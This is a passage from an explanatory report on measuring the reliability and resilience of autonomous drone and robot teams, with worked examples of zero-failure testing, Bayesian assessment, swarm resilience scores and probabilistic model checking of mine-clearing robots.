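| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At 20 searches a day, the rescue service could show a reliability of 0.99 in 15 days, but showing 0.999 would take 150 days. Even a team with a true reliability of 0.999, which fails a tenth as often as the 0.99 requirement allows, has only a 74% chance of passing a test of 299 searches without a failure, so the rescue service would reject it about a quarter of the time.

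The calculation depends heavily on the searches being independent. If the drones' cameras fail in fog and the tester flies 20 searches on each of 15 days, one foggy day could produce 20 failures, while 15 clear days would produce none. For this fault, the tester has sampled 15 days of weather rather than 300 separate cases. Fifteen days without a failure would support a daily reliability of only about 0.82.

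### When failures must be very rare

The same calculation gives absurd results when a failure could kill many people. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They defend it as reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. However, it is difficult to show that an aircraft meets this requirement.

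NASA engineers examined a similar requirement, also in 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the objection that software doesn't wear out and is simply correct or incorrect, so a failure probability might seem meaningless. They answer that the surroundings feed the program a random sequence of inputs, and some of these lead to errors. If the program handles K inputs an hour and each has a probability p of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is approximately

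P = 1 − e^(−Ktp)

A system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a 10-hour mission must have a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is more than 1.1 million years when testing one copy of the system and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. The zero-failure rule would require about three times as many test hours.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a separate trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion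 miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars are safer than human drivers, deaths will be rarer and the estimate will take longer.

Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure, but their rates depend on which events count as failures. Google's test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles, seven of them too minor for an official report. Counting all 11 gives a rate of about 850 crashes per 100 million miles, while counting only the four more serious ones gives about 310. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or perhaps 382 including unreported ones. Comparing 310 with 382 would be misleading, because it would make the cars look safer than people by leaving out the cars' minor crashes while including the drivers' unreported ones.

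A larger fleet could drive the 275 million miles sooner. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculates that 10,000 cars would take about six weeks. But this would mean allowing 10,000 cars onto the roads before the evidence exists, and a shared fault would affect all of them at once. She warns that overly strict standards could prevent the widespread use that would be the true test.

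Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that testers can still quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He therefore thinks that standards are unlikely to require quantification explicitly, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends testing with statistical samples, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

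The search team can realistically test whether its drones find walkers reliably enough. One failure in 100 searches of 40 minutes is about 0.015 failures per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability. But the same drones might have to fly a million hours without falling on someone, and 299 searches amount to only about 200 hours. The rescue service therefore needs separate figures for missed walkers and falling drones, and test flights can realistically provide only the first.

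### The mix of day and night

A reliability figure also depends on the operational profile, the set of situations that a system will meet in use and how often each occurs. Suppose that the drones succeed in 99% of searches by day and 80% at night. If 10% of searches take place at night, their overall reliability is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.971

If half take place at night, it is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.895

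With a threshold of 0.95, the drones pass in the first case and fail in the second, although nothing about them has changed. The profile can also change which of two teams is more reliable. A rival team that succeeds in 96% of searches, day or night, is less reliable than the first team if 10% of searches are at night, but more reliable if half are.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that the reliability of any software is specific to its environment. They wrote in 1993 that testers couldn't use reliability figures from one environment to predict those in another, because nobody knew how to describe the "stress" that an environment puts on software. Engineers can often relate a motor's life to its temperature and load, but they have no comparable scale for saying that one hillside is 20% harder than another for a person-detecting program.

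The tester can avoid fixing the profile by reporting day and night separately, so that each rescue service can weight the two figures by its own records. This works well with two conditions, although showing a reliability of 0.99 in each takes 598 clean searches in total instead of 299. If the tester also separates fog from clear air, steep ground from flat, and six drones from four, the 16 combinations require 4,784 clean searches. Each figure is still an average over everything the tester hasn't separated, such as the colour of the walker's coat.

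### An opponent who chooses the conditions

Smugglers, unlike the weather, can respond to a drone's weaknesses. If they learn that a coastguard's drones detect 99% of boats by day but only 80% at night, they may switch to crossing at night. If they originally made 10% of their crossings at night and then made all of them at night, the overall detection rate would fall from 97.1% to 80%, even though the drones had developed no fault. Publishing separate figures for day and night would help the next buyer, but it would also help smugglers choose when to cross.

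A cautious tester could report only the worst figure, 80%, which would hold however the smugglers divided their crossings between day and night. But an opponent can also create conditions the tester didn't include, for example by jamming the radio link or towing a decoy. DoD recommends adversarial testing, in which a team can act as the opponent. This is good for finding weaknesses, but the success rate then depends on the team's skill and how long it had to practise. If the team defeats the drones in 3 of 50 attempts, that doesn't show that a real opponent would succeed 6% of the time.

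Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones. Defending against an enemy tends to require sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative design needed to guard against a system's own faults. A navy might therefore reasonably choose a boat that breaks down more often if it is harder for an enemy to hit. That boat would have a worse reliability figure in a peaceful harbour, even if it were more likely to complete a wartime mission.

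### A new system after every update

The zero-failure rule applies to a system that stays the same throughout the test. If developers update the search software every week and the tester flies 20 searches a day, each version completes at most 140 searches. Even if none fails, this supports a reliability of only about 0.979. With daily updates, each version completes 20 searches and the figure is 0.86. At either rate, the tester could continue for years without showing a reliability of 0.99 for any version.

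Most updates change only part of the software, so discarding all the earlier evidence would be wasteful, but the tester needs a reason to keep it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, which could be worse by any amount. They conclude that the only apparent way to gain high confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing it cause a failure.

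Testers can partly guard against this with regression tests, which repeat old tests on the new version. These can reveal that an update has broken something, but only in situations the old tests covered. DoD also recommends isolating critical code from noncritical code. If the program that keeps drones apart is properly separate, an update to the map display shouldn't cause a collision. Changes within a machine-learning model are harder to isolate. Retraining to improve detection in fog can alter the whole model, and the new version may miss people in bright sunshine whom the old one would have found.

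### Growth curves

With a reliability growth curve, a statistician can use failures in earlier versions to estimate the current version's reliability without a long test of that version alone. Testers record when each failure occurs, engineers fix its cause, and the statistician fits the curve to the lengthening gaps between failures.

For example, suppose the search team has 20 failures in its first 100 hours of flying and 40 by the time it has flown 400 hours. Both points lie on the curve

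failures so far = 2√t

where t is the number of hours flown. Over the whole period, the team failed once every 10 hours on average. But the slope of the curve at 400 hours is 1/√400, or 0.05, which means that the current version fails about once every 20 hours. The probability of completing a 40-minute search is then about 0.967. To reach 0.99 on the same curve, the team would have to fly about 4,400 hours in all.

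In its September 2025 guidebook, DoD recommends such curves for autonomous systems. It suggests plotting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, and using the trend to estimate when the system will be good enough. It also says testers should set clear goals early, choose a model that suits the data, actively manage the fixes, and make sure the data are good enough. A poor choice of model or badly estimated parameters can make the results unreliable, and simple models may not suit complex systems.

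The warning that most models don't account for changes in the environment applies especially to the drones. If the tests begin in a foggy March and end in a clear June, failures will become rarer even if the engineers fix nothing, and the curve will look like growth. Conversely, a developer who makes the searches harder as the drones improve may see no growth, even though harder searches are the responsible next step.

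Reliability growth also usually slows. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Testing time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. They explain that the faults that cause failures most often are usually found first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

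Butler and Finelli tried to extend a growth curve to the one-in-a-billion requirement. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the probability that a program failed on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that improvement continued at the same rate, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. A growth curve may still be useful for a team that fails once every 20 hours, if the weather and routes stay comparable.

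### Starting from a belief

Counting evidence from outside the test can also reduce the amount of testing needed. The zero-failure rule requires 299 clean searches no matter how careful or experienced the drones' manufacturer is. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seems before the test, and updates it with the results. But hardly anyone could honestly specify a full prior for a new drone team, and a convenient choice could make the result look better than it should.

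Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. The assessor might say, "I am 80% sure that the team fails in at most 1 search in 1,000." Many priors agree with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. If the assessor wants to show that the team fails in at most 1 search in 100, the worst prior puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 100, where a bad team has the best chance of passing. After n clean searches, the assessor can be at least this confident that the team meets the requirement:

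0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 173 searches. The table shows how the number depends on the initial belief.

| Belief before the test | Clean searches needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% sure of at most 1 failure in 1,000 | 326 |
| 80% sure of at most 1 failure in 1,000 | 173 |
| 90% sure of at most 1 failure in 1,000 | 83 |
| 80% sure of at most 1 failure in 200 | 310 |

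The Bayesian method can save many searches, but only for an assessor who is already fairly sure that the team is much better than required. In the first and last rows, it takes more searches than the zero-failure rule, which is possible because the two methods use different kinds of confidence. The zero-failure rule limits how often a bad team would pass, whereas the Bayesian figure is how sure the assessor should be that this particular team is good.

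A single failure during the test reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. This happens because the statement "at most 1 in 1,000" is consistent with the 80% belonging entirely to teams that never fail, and one failure rules those teams out. To avoid this, the assessor has to state a second belief before the test, such as that the failure probability is certainly no lower than 1 in 100,000. A test with one failure then needs about 845 searches to reach 95% confidence.

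Much of the argument is then about the initial belief rather than the test. One assessor may be 80% sure because the manufacturer's previous drones worked well, while another is 90% sure on the same evidence and asks for less than half as many searches. The method can also help with updates, since the old version's record is a reason for confidence in the new one. But somebody still has to decide how much of that confidence to keep after the update, and failure-free searches can't settle this until the new version has flown enough of them.

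### Searches in a computer

Simulation seems to remove the shortage of tests. A computer could run 100,000 searches overnight, with any mixture of fog and darkness, and repeat them after every update. It would also record the simulated walker's exact position, so nobody would have to check the results by hand. A million simulators running at normal speed could complete Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours in a little over a year.

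However, those hours would measure only the reliability of the simulated drones. Suppose the team succeeds in 99.7% of 100,000 simulated searches. The statistical uncertainty is tiny, but if the simulator draws every walker in a bright jacket, the drones may be much worse at finding someone in brown. Person-detecting software is particularly sensitive to such differences between simulation and reality, because it may respond to details of computer-generated pictures that a human wouldn't notice.

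The tester can check the simulator against real flights, but this again requires many flights. Thirty real searches without a failure support a reliability of only about 0.905. A claim of 0.997 would still depend on the simulator, and confirming it with real flights alone would take about 1,000 searches without a failure. Reliability computed from mathematical models of robot teams has the same weakness.

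Simulation is more convincing for choosing which real searches to fly. If the simulated drones fail mostly when dusk and strong wind coincide, the tester can fly half of the real searches on windy evenings and see whether the real drones fail then too. The raw success rate from those flights would understate reliability in ordinary use, so the tester would have to weight the results by how often such evenings occur. That requires an operational profile, which a rescue service could probably build from its callout records.

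## Why do resilience scores disagree?

A reliability figure gives little information about what happens after something goes wrong. Suppose two teams of drones always finish a search on time if they lose no drones. Team A loses a drone in 1% of searches and never finishes those on time. Team B loses a drone in 20% of searches but still finishes 95% of those on time. Both teams finish 99% of all searches on time, so they are equally reliable. In a storm that costs each team a drone in half of its searches, team A would finish on time in 50% of searches and team B in 97.5%. Team B is more resilient because it copes better with losing a drone.

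*A Testing Framework for E2E Zero Trust*, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, describes separate flight tests for reliability and resilience. For reliability, testers repeat a set of demanding flights and count how many the drones complete before a failure. For resilience, they check whether the drones can recover from a failure, such as a stopped motor, or carry on despite it. The tests begin in an indoor laboratory, move to a netted outdoor cage and end in the open. The framework has no score for resilience, so it offers no way to rank two fleets that both recover.

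Resilience testers can cause the disturbance themselves, so they need fewer searches. In normal use, team A would need about 2,000 searches to lose 20 drones, but a tester could switch off one drone in each of 20 searches. But the tester then has to decide what to switch off, when to do it, and what counts as recovery.

### Woods's four meanings

Woods (2015) found that researchers were using "resilience" to mean four different things. The table gives a possible test of each for the search drones.

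| Meaning | What the team can do | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Return to normal after a disturbance | Switch off two drones after 20 minutes and time how long the others take to get back on schedule |
| Robustness | Keep working as intended through a disturbance | Fly in stronger and stronger winds until the search slows down |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretch when a surprise pushes it past its limits | Send a helicopter through the search area without telling the developers beforehand |
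| Sustained adaptability | Go on adapting as conditions change over the years | Follow the team through several seasons of new drones, operators and tasks |

The first test takes an afternoon and the last takes years, and a team of drones can do well on one test and badly on another. Drones that search at full speed in winds up to 12 metres per second but crash at 13 are robust within that limit and brittle beyond it. Drones that slow down at 8 metres per second but can still search one slope at 15 are less robust and more extensible.

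Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, presents all four meanings of resilience as desirable outcomes for military systems. That is reasonable advice for a designer, but a contract that requires a "resilient" drone team without specifying a meaning could be read in any of the four ways.

### Robustness or resilience?

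Researchers distinguish robustness from resilience in two ways. The first is by timing: a robust team keeps its performance during a disturbance, and a resilient team regains it afterwards. The second is by whether the disturbance was foreseen: a robust team copes with disturbances its designers expected, and a resilient team also copes with unexpected ones.

The distinctions by timing and by foresight can classify the same behaviour in opposite ways. A drone that drifts off course in a gust and comes back, as its designers intended, is resilient by timing but robust by foresight. If it instead holds its course through a helicopter's downdraught, which nobody had considered, it is robust by timing but resilient by foresight. The 2015 working group's definitions of robustness and resilience both include unforeseen events, so they fit only the distinction by timing.

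*Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* distinguishes the three terms in its title mainly by timing. In this 2026 comparison of route plans for contested areas, the resilient plan lets a mission recover after a disruption has occurred. Sending more machines raised the probability of success under the robust plan but lowered it under the efficient one, partly because of how the study defined success. For example, if a hypothetical mission needs all six of its drones to arrive and each has a 90% chance, it succeeds 53% of the time, and adding a seventh drone that must also arrive lowers this to 48%. If only one drone needs to arrive, adding a seventh raises the probability of success.

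Other researchers use "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) reports, under the heading "Robustness to loss magnitude", how much of an area a swarm still covers after losing between 10% and 50% of its members, then concludes that the best method shows "superior resilience". The figures give coverage after the losses but not recovery times, so a reader can't tell how quickly the survivors closed the gaps.

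### The area under the dip

The best-known way to put rebound into numbers comes from earthquake engineering. In 2003, Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed plotting the quality of a community's infrastructure over time and measuring the area lost between the earthquake and full recovery. With performance Q on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is

loss = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

where the integral runs from the disturbance to the recovery. A shallower dip or a quicker recovery makes the loss smaller.

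Suppose one drone team's performance falls from 1 to 0.5 for 10 minutes and another's falls from 1 to 0 for 5 minutes, before both recover to 1. The first team loses 0.5 × 10 = 5 performance-minutes and the second loses 1 × 5 = 5, so they are equally resilient when measured by total performance lost.

For a search, that may be the right answer. If Q is the rate at which the team covers ground, each performance-minute lost adds one minute to the search, so both teams finish a 40-minute search in 45 minutes. But suppose the drones also relay the ground party's radio, and voices get through only while the network has at least 0.4 of its normal capacity. The first team keeps the party in contact throughout, while the second cuts it off for 5 minutes, so only the first succeeds if the mission needs continuous contact.

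A different mission would favour the second team. If the drones are sending video that needs at least 0.8 of normal capacity but can be interrupted for up to 6 minutes, the second team's 5-minute gap is acceptable and the first team's 10-minute gap is not. The area is a good measure when a team can make up lost work later. Otherwise, the tester also needs to know how deep the dip was and how long it lasted.

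### Swarm scores from 2025

Several researchers have devised scores for drone swarms that include more than the area. In *Dynamic Recovery and a Resilience Metric for UAV Swarms Under Attack*, Hu, Zong and colleagues (2025) simulated ten fixed-wing drones and removed the five with the most radio links at 2 seconds. The survivors began adding new links at 4 seconds. They settled into coordinated flight after 66.88 seconds when the researchers' own method chose the links, and after 82.45 seconds when the links were random.

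Their score has three parts:

- the time from the attack to the end of the repair, divided by the time from the repair until the survivors settle
- a factor that shrinks as the survivors take longer to settle
- the average performance after settling, compared with a chosen share of the performance before the attack.

Hu and colleagues also calculated two older scores for the same simulations, one from Bai and colleagues (2020) and one from Francis and Bekera (2014). On all three scores, a higher number means more resilience.

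| Score | Chosen links | Random links |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 1.0957 | 1.6593 |
| Francis and Bekera | 0.1416 | 0.1968 |
| New score | 0.7750 | 0.4641 |

The random method is more resilient on both older scores, by 51% and 39%, but the chosen links are more resilient on the new one, by 67%. All three scores measure the same simulated drone behaviour, so the disagreement comes entirely from the formulas.

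Hu and colleagues argue that the older scores leave out the time the survivors take to settle, and that a swarm that settles sooner should count as more resilient. This is plausible for drones that must fly in formation. But they derived the new score from the aims of their own repair method, which chooses links to make the survivors settle quickly, so that method's better score is to be expected. It also added four links, compared with two for the random method.

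The first part of the score increases if the swarm waits longer before starting the repair and then settles just as quickly. In the simulation, this part is 2.03 seconds divided by 62.85 seconds, or about 0.03. Waiting 4 seconds instead of 2 would have roughly doubled it. The researchers regard the wait as time for the swarm to absorb the attack and prepare, but a buyer would probably not prefer drones that react later.

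*Resilient Task Allocation for UAV Swarms* (2025) takes a different approach, meant for deciding how much spare equipment to send before a mission begins. Its basic quantity is task capacity, the equipment the swarm is carrying divided by the equipment the task needs. The planner sets a baseline, which is the capacity the mission should have, and a floor, below which it collapses. With one of the formula's two adjustable factors set to zero, the score is

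score = average of (capacity − floor)/(baseline − floor) × e^(b(P − 1))

as long as the capacity stays at or above the floor. If it falls below, the score is zero. P is the probability of interruption and b is the other adjustable factor.

This score separates the two teams that lost 5 performance-minutes each. In a 40-minute mission with a baseline of 1 and a floor of 0.4, the team that fell to 0.5 scores about 0.79 before the adjustment for P, and the team that fell to 0 scores zero. However, even a brief drop below the floor reduces the whole score to zero. A team that stays at 0.41 for the whole mission scores about 0.02, while one that works perfectly except for a single second at 0.39 scores zero.

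The adjustment for P is meant to give more credit for keeping the same capacity in more dangerous conditions. With b set to 1, the same capacity record scores 49% more at an interruption probability of 0.6 than at 0.2. A developer could therefore raise the score by claiming that the mission was more dangerous. The researchers describe the effect of P inconsistently, writing first that the score falls as P rises and later that it increases.

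A simulation of three task areas used interruption probabilities from 0.2 to 0.6. In one run at a probability of 0.2, the capacity for one task fell in three steps and levelled off at about 0.4. That task would still receive a small score if the floor were 0.3, but zero if it were 0.5.

Neither 2025 score comes from flights with real drones. Nor do the figures in *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026), which is closer to the rescue service's problem. In its simulation, eight miniature drones search a grid of 64 squares, each 1.5 metres across, and one reports a bad battery after 8 seconds. The researchers record how long the others take to pick up its tasks and how many tasks are reassigned. The delay is easy to interpret, but a high number of reassigned tasks may mean that the others are good at taking over or that the failed drone had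 a lot left to do.

### Choosing what to plot

All of these scores start with a performance variable, and the same recovery can look different depending on which variable is used. Hu and colleagues use a weighted sum of four: uniform movement (54%), messages between drones (25%), coverage of the area (15%) and remaining battery (5%). They obtained these weights by judging the relative importance of each pair of variables. A swarm that covered none of the area could therefore still have a performance of about 0.85 if it did perfectly on the other three. A rescue service would probably put most of the weight on coverage.

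Coverage alone isn't enough either. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) lists coverage, connectivity, the number of available drones and energy use as informative, but notes that none of them shows on its own that the service is continuing. The search drones might photograph the whole hillside while a broken link stopped the pictures from reaching the operator.

*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In a simulated experiment, drones formed a picture in the air, with some positions more important than others, and the researchers then destroyed up to 75% of the drones. Some control methods kept the survivors in their positions and never moved them to more important ones. Every survivor still had a place, so a count of occupied positions would look good. But after half the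 swarm was destroyed, these methods filled only about half of the important positions. The researchers' own method moved survivors into the gaps and regained 90% of the important part of the picture in 96% of runs.

A resilience score could also include the effort of recovery. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures the extra work a robot needs to return to acceptable performance, relative to the work that remained when the disturbance struck. This would distinguish a search team that replans its routes from one that flies over the same ground twice. Both might finish on time, but the second would have less battery left for the next search.

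### Recovered compared with what?

After losing two of its six drones, the search team can't return to its old speed if the other four are already flying as fast as they can. Its performance stays at 4/6, or 0.67, for the rest of the search when compared with that of six drones, but may return to 1.0 within a minute when compared with that of four healthy drones. A rescue service that needs the hillside searched by dark would want the first figure, while an engineer checking whether the drones shared out the work properly would want the second.

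*Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) distinguishes elastic systems, which return to their old state, from plastic systems, which adapt to a new one. For plastic systems, it proposes measuring durability, which is how well the new state holds up over time. By that measure, four drones that search steadily at 0.67 could count as a success.

The baseline can also favour a system that started out worse. In *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms*, one method's coverage of the area fell from 89.2% after a 10% loss to 83.3% after a 50% loss, while another's fell from 91.9% to 83.1%. The two ended almost level, but a score based on the drop (5.9 percentage points against 8.8) would make the first look much more resilient, mainly because it started with lower coverage.

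### Which disturbance, and for how long?

Hu and colleagues removed the best-connected half of their swarm, as a clever enemy might. In the experiment where drones formed a picture, half were also removed, but at random, which is more like a run of motor faults. Losing half the swarm therefore means something very different in each test. Both tests also assume that a failed drone disappears. A drone that stays in the air and reports the wrong position could do more harm, because the others would still use that position to plan.

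The size of the loss also affects the comparison. After a 50% loss, the picture-forming method took a median of 186 time steps to recover, compared with 128 for a rival method in which drones in effect bid for positions. After a 75% loss, the picture-forming method recovered in 71% of runs and the bidding method in 88%. A tester who set a limit of 150 steps would count most of the picture-forming method's recoveries after a 50% loss as failures, although nearly all of its runs eventually recovered.

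A longer observation period can raise or lower a score. Suppose a tester divides the 5 performance-minutes lost by the length of the observation period and subtracts the result from 1. The score is 0.5 over 10 minutes, 0.875 over 40 minutes and almost 0.99 over 400 minutes, so a manufacturer would have a reason to prefer the longest period.

If the team never recovers, a longer period lowers the score instead. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) gives the example of four drones carrying a load together. When one fails, transport performance falls from 1.0 to 0.75, below the required 0.80, and the others have to land and replan. The score is the share of time for which performance met the requirement. If the drone failed after 10 minutes, the score would be 0.5 over 20 minutes and 0.1 over 100. If measurement started just after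 the failure, the score would be 0.

A fixed period can also be too short for a larger swarm. Hu and colleagues observed ten drones for 100 seconds. When they removed 25 drones from a swarm of 50, the survivors took 137 seconds to settle with the chosen links and 146 with random ones, so a tester who stopped at 100 seconds would have seen no recovery with either method.

### Can anyone score a surprise?

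If a tester fixed and published the performance variable, the baseline, the disturbances and the period, they would have a complete quantitative definition of recovery from those disturbances. Defining resilience to disturbances that nobody has listed is harder, and many people want resilience for exactly those.

In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods describes resilience as a set of capabilities for future action when conditions change, including the ability to notice early signs of trouble, and objects to treating it as something a system has. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), he distinguishes resilience in this sense from rebound and robustness. If Woods is right, a record of how quickly the drones recovered from ten planned failures is at best indirect evidence of resilience.

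Reliability is also about the future, but testers routinely estimate it from past searches because they have some idea of which situations the drones will meet and how often. Nobody has that information about surprises, so testers can't take a fair sample of them.

A resilience score can be useful without covering every disturbance. The National Academies' *National Earthquake Resilience* (2011) quotes an earlier federal report in favour of consistent measures, which would let communities keep report cards and compare themselves with one another. If two drone teams face the same ten published disturbances and one recovers twice as fast, a buyer learns which team handles those disturbances better, but can't assume that it would also do better on a disturbance outside the test.

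Publishing the list changes what the score measures. Developers will prepare for the ten disturbances, as they should, but the drones may then do well only on those ten. By the foresight distinction, the score now measures robustness. Many rescue services would still want it, since lost drones and broken radio links are common enough to justify preparing for them.

The tester could learn something about how teams handle surprises by keeping a few more disturbances secret until the day of the trial. Suppose two teams both score 0.9 on the published list, but one scores 0.8 on the secret disturbances and the other 0.4. The team that scored 0.8 probably depends less on preparation. However, once the developers have seen the secret disturbances, the tester has to invent new ones, and next year's scores may not be comparable with this year's.

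The list of secret disturbances would also be short. If a team copes with all five disturbances on a list, the test shows with 95% confidence only that its success rate is at least about 55%. That bound holds only if the tester drew the five at random from all the surprises the team might meet, but the tester can include only those they thought of.

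## How far can formal models turn team behaviour into a probability?

Field tests of a whole team are slow, and a tester who wants to compare teams of three, four and six drones in fog and in clear air has to repeat them for every combination. The alternative is to measure each drone separately and calculate how the team will perform, mainly through probabilistic model checking. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the team and states a property precisely, and a program computes the probability that the property holds in the model.

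Classical model checking checks whether something can happen. Giampapa (2013), in *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems*, argued that likelihood is more useful for robots. A proof that a drone could crash on a hillside is of little use to a rescue service, because almost anything can happen to a drone there.

### A search as a Markov chain

The simplest model is a discrete-time Markov chain. It has a finite list of states, a starting state and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to the other states or staying put at the next step. Labels such as "success" mark the states that matter. The model assumes that the next step depends only on the present state, not on how the system got there.

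Suppose a search drone is flying over the slope where the walker is lying. Each minute, it has a 10% chance of flagging the walker and a 2% chance of breaking down. Otherwise it keeps searching. This chain has three states: searching, success and broken down.

The engineer then writes the property in a probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time and how likely it is. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) gives this example:

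P=? [F "success"]

The query returns the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled "success". Replacing "=?" with "≥0.9" turns it into a requirement that the model either meets or fails. A similar query gives an expected total, such as the average battery charge used.

PRISM, a widely used model checker, answers the query by turning the chain into equations. If x is the probability of success for a drone that is still searching, then

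x = 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.88 × x

and x is 0.10/0.12, or about 0.83. A realistic model has an equation for every state, and PRISM solves them all together. If the query includes a deadline, the program moves the probabilities forward one step at a time instead. The drone's chance of success within 10 minutes is about 0.60. Neither calculation uses random sampling, so two testers with the same model and query will get the same answer.

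This chain describes a real drone poorly, because the drone's chance of finding the walker depends on which ground it has already covered. The engineer can add the covered ground to the state, but if the hillside has 200 squares and each is either covered or not, that alone makes 2²⁰⁰ states, a number with 61 digits. Model checkers such as Storm therefore reduce a model before checking it (*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a 2026 tutorial), but the engineer usually has to simplify the model before giving it to the checker.

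### The mine-clearing robots

In *Toward A Quantitative Method for Assuring Coordinated Autonomy*, Chaki, Dolan and Giampapa (2013) called the difficulty of assuring coordinated autonomous systems one of the biggest obstacles to buying and deploying them. Their group at Carnegie Mellon University, funded by the US Department of Defense, applied probabilistic model checking to teams of robots that clear mines from ground divided into cells.

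Giampapa describes two ways of coordinating the robots. In the first, each cell belongs to exactly one robot, and the robots work independently. In the second, the whole team moves together behind a leader that detects, defuses and marks the mines. If an explosion disables the leader, a follower takes its place.

The group used two main measures. Mission success is the probability that the team covers every cell without blowing up or missing a mine. Coverage is the expected number of cells that the team defuses or marks as mined. Missing one mine in a hundred hardly changes coverage, but it makes the mission a failure.

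The researchers gave the robots low or high probabilities of detecting a mine and of defusing it, and varied the size of the team. Detection contributed more to mission success than defusal. Success was most likely with five robots, but three did nearly as well. In the coverage results, two robots were enough if they followed a leader and were good at detecting mines.

An invented mission with ten mines shows how such results can arise. The robots follow a leader, and any mine the leader misses stays in the ground. A failed defusal sets off the mine and destroys the leader, but the next robot carries on. The mission succeeds if the team finds every mine and at least one robot survives.

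| Robots | Success with detection 0.90, defusal 0.95 | Success with detection 0.95, defusal 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

A single robot has to detect and defuse all ten mines, so it makes no difference whether its detection or defusal probability is higher. In a larger team, followers can replace a destroyed leader, but no robot goes back for a missed mine. With a detection probability of 0.90, the probability of success can't exceed 0.90¹⁰, or about 0.35, however many robots follow. If the followers also scanned the ground, they could catch some of the leader's misses, and how well the leader detects mines would matter less. So the advantage of good detection depends on the team's strategy as well as on the mines.

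The calculation also magnifies measurement errors. If a robot detects 90 of 100 practice mines, the 95% confidence interval for its detection probability runs from about 0.82 to 0.95. For a team of three with a defusal probability of 0.95, the calculated probability of mission success then ranges from about 0.14 to 0.60. A model checker given the measured value of 0.90 would output only 0.345, so the engineer would have to run it again with 0.82 and 0.95 to see the range.

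### Ten mines on two kinds of ground

The table assumes that the robot clears or misses each mine independently of the others. A single robot with a detection probability of 0.90 and a defusal probability of 0.95 clears any one mine with probability 0.855, and all ten with probability 0.855¹⁰, or about 0.21.

Now suppose that half the missions take place on sand, where the robot detects 99% of mines, and half on gravel, where it detects 81%. The average is still 90%, but the probability of clearing all ten mines is

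0.95¹⁰ × (0.99¹⁰ + 0.81¹⁰)/2 ≈ 0.31

This is about 50% higher. The missed mines are now concentrated in the gravel missions, so more missions have no missed mines.

Assuming independence can also make a team look better than it is. If two robots scan the same cell and each independently misses 10% of mines, the pair misses 1%. With the mixture of sand and gravel, the pair misses about 1.8%, because gravel hides mines from both robots.

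A tester can check the assumption in the field if the list of mines found and missed shows which mission each mine belonged to. In 60 missions with ten mines each, the robot should find every mine in about 21 missions if the mines are independent, and in about 31 under the mixture. Chance would typically move either figure by about four, so 60 missions would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart.

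The engineer could then start the Markov chain with a step that chooses sand or gravel, and PRISM would give the correct 0.31. But somebody first has to suspect that the ground matters and measure detection separately on sand and gravel.

Assuming independence is attractive partly because it keeps models small. The six search drones can be arranged over 200 squares in 64 trillion ways, while six separate chains of 200 states have only 1,200 states in total. Giampapa notes that separate models can be combined only if the parts are independent or nearly so, but adds that some interactions may have little effect on the mission.

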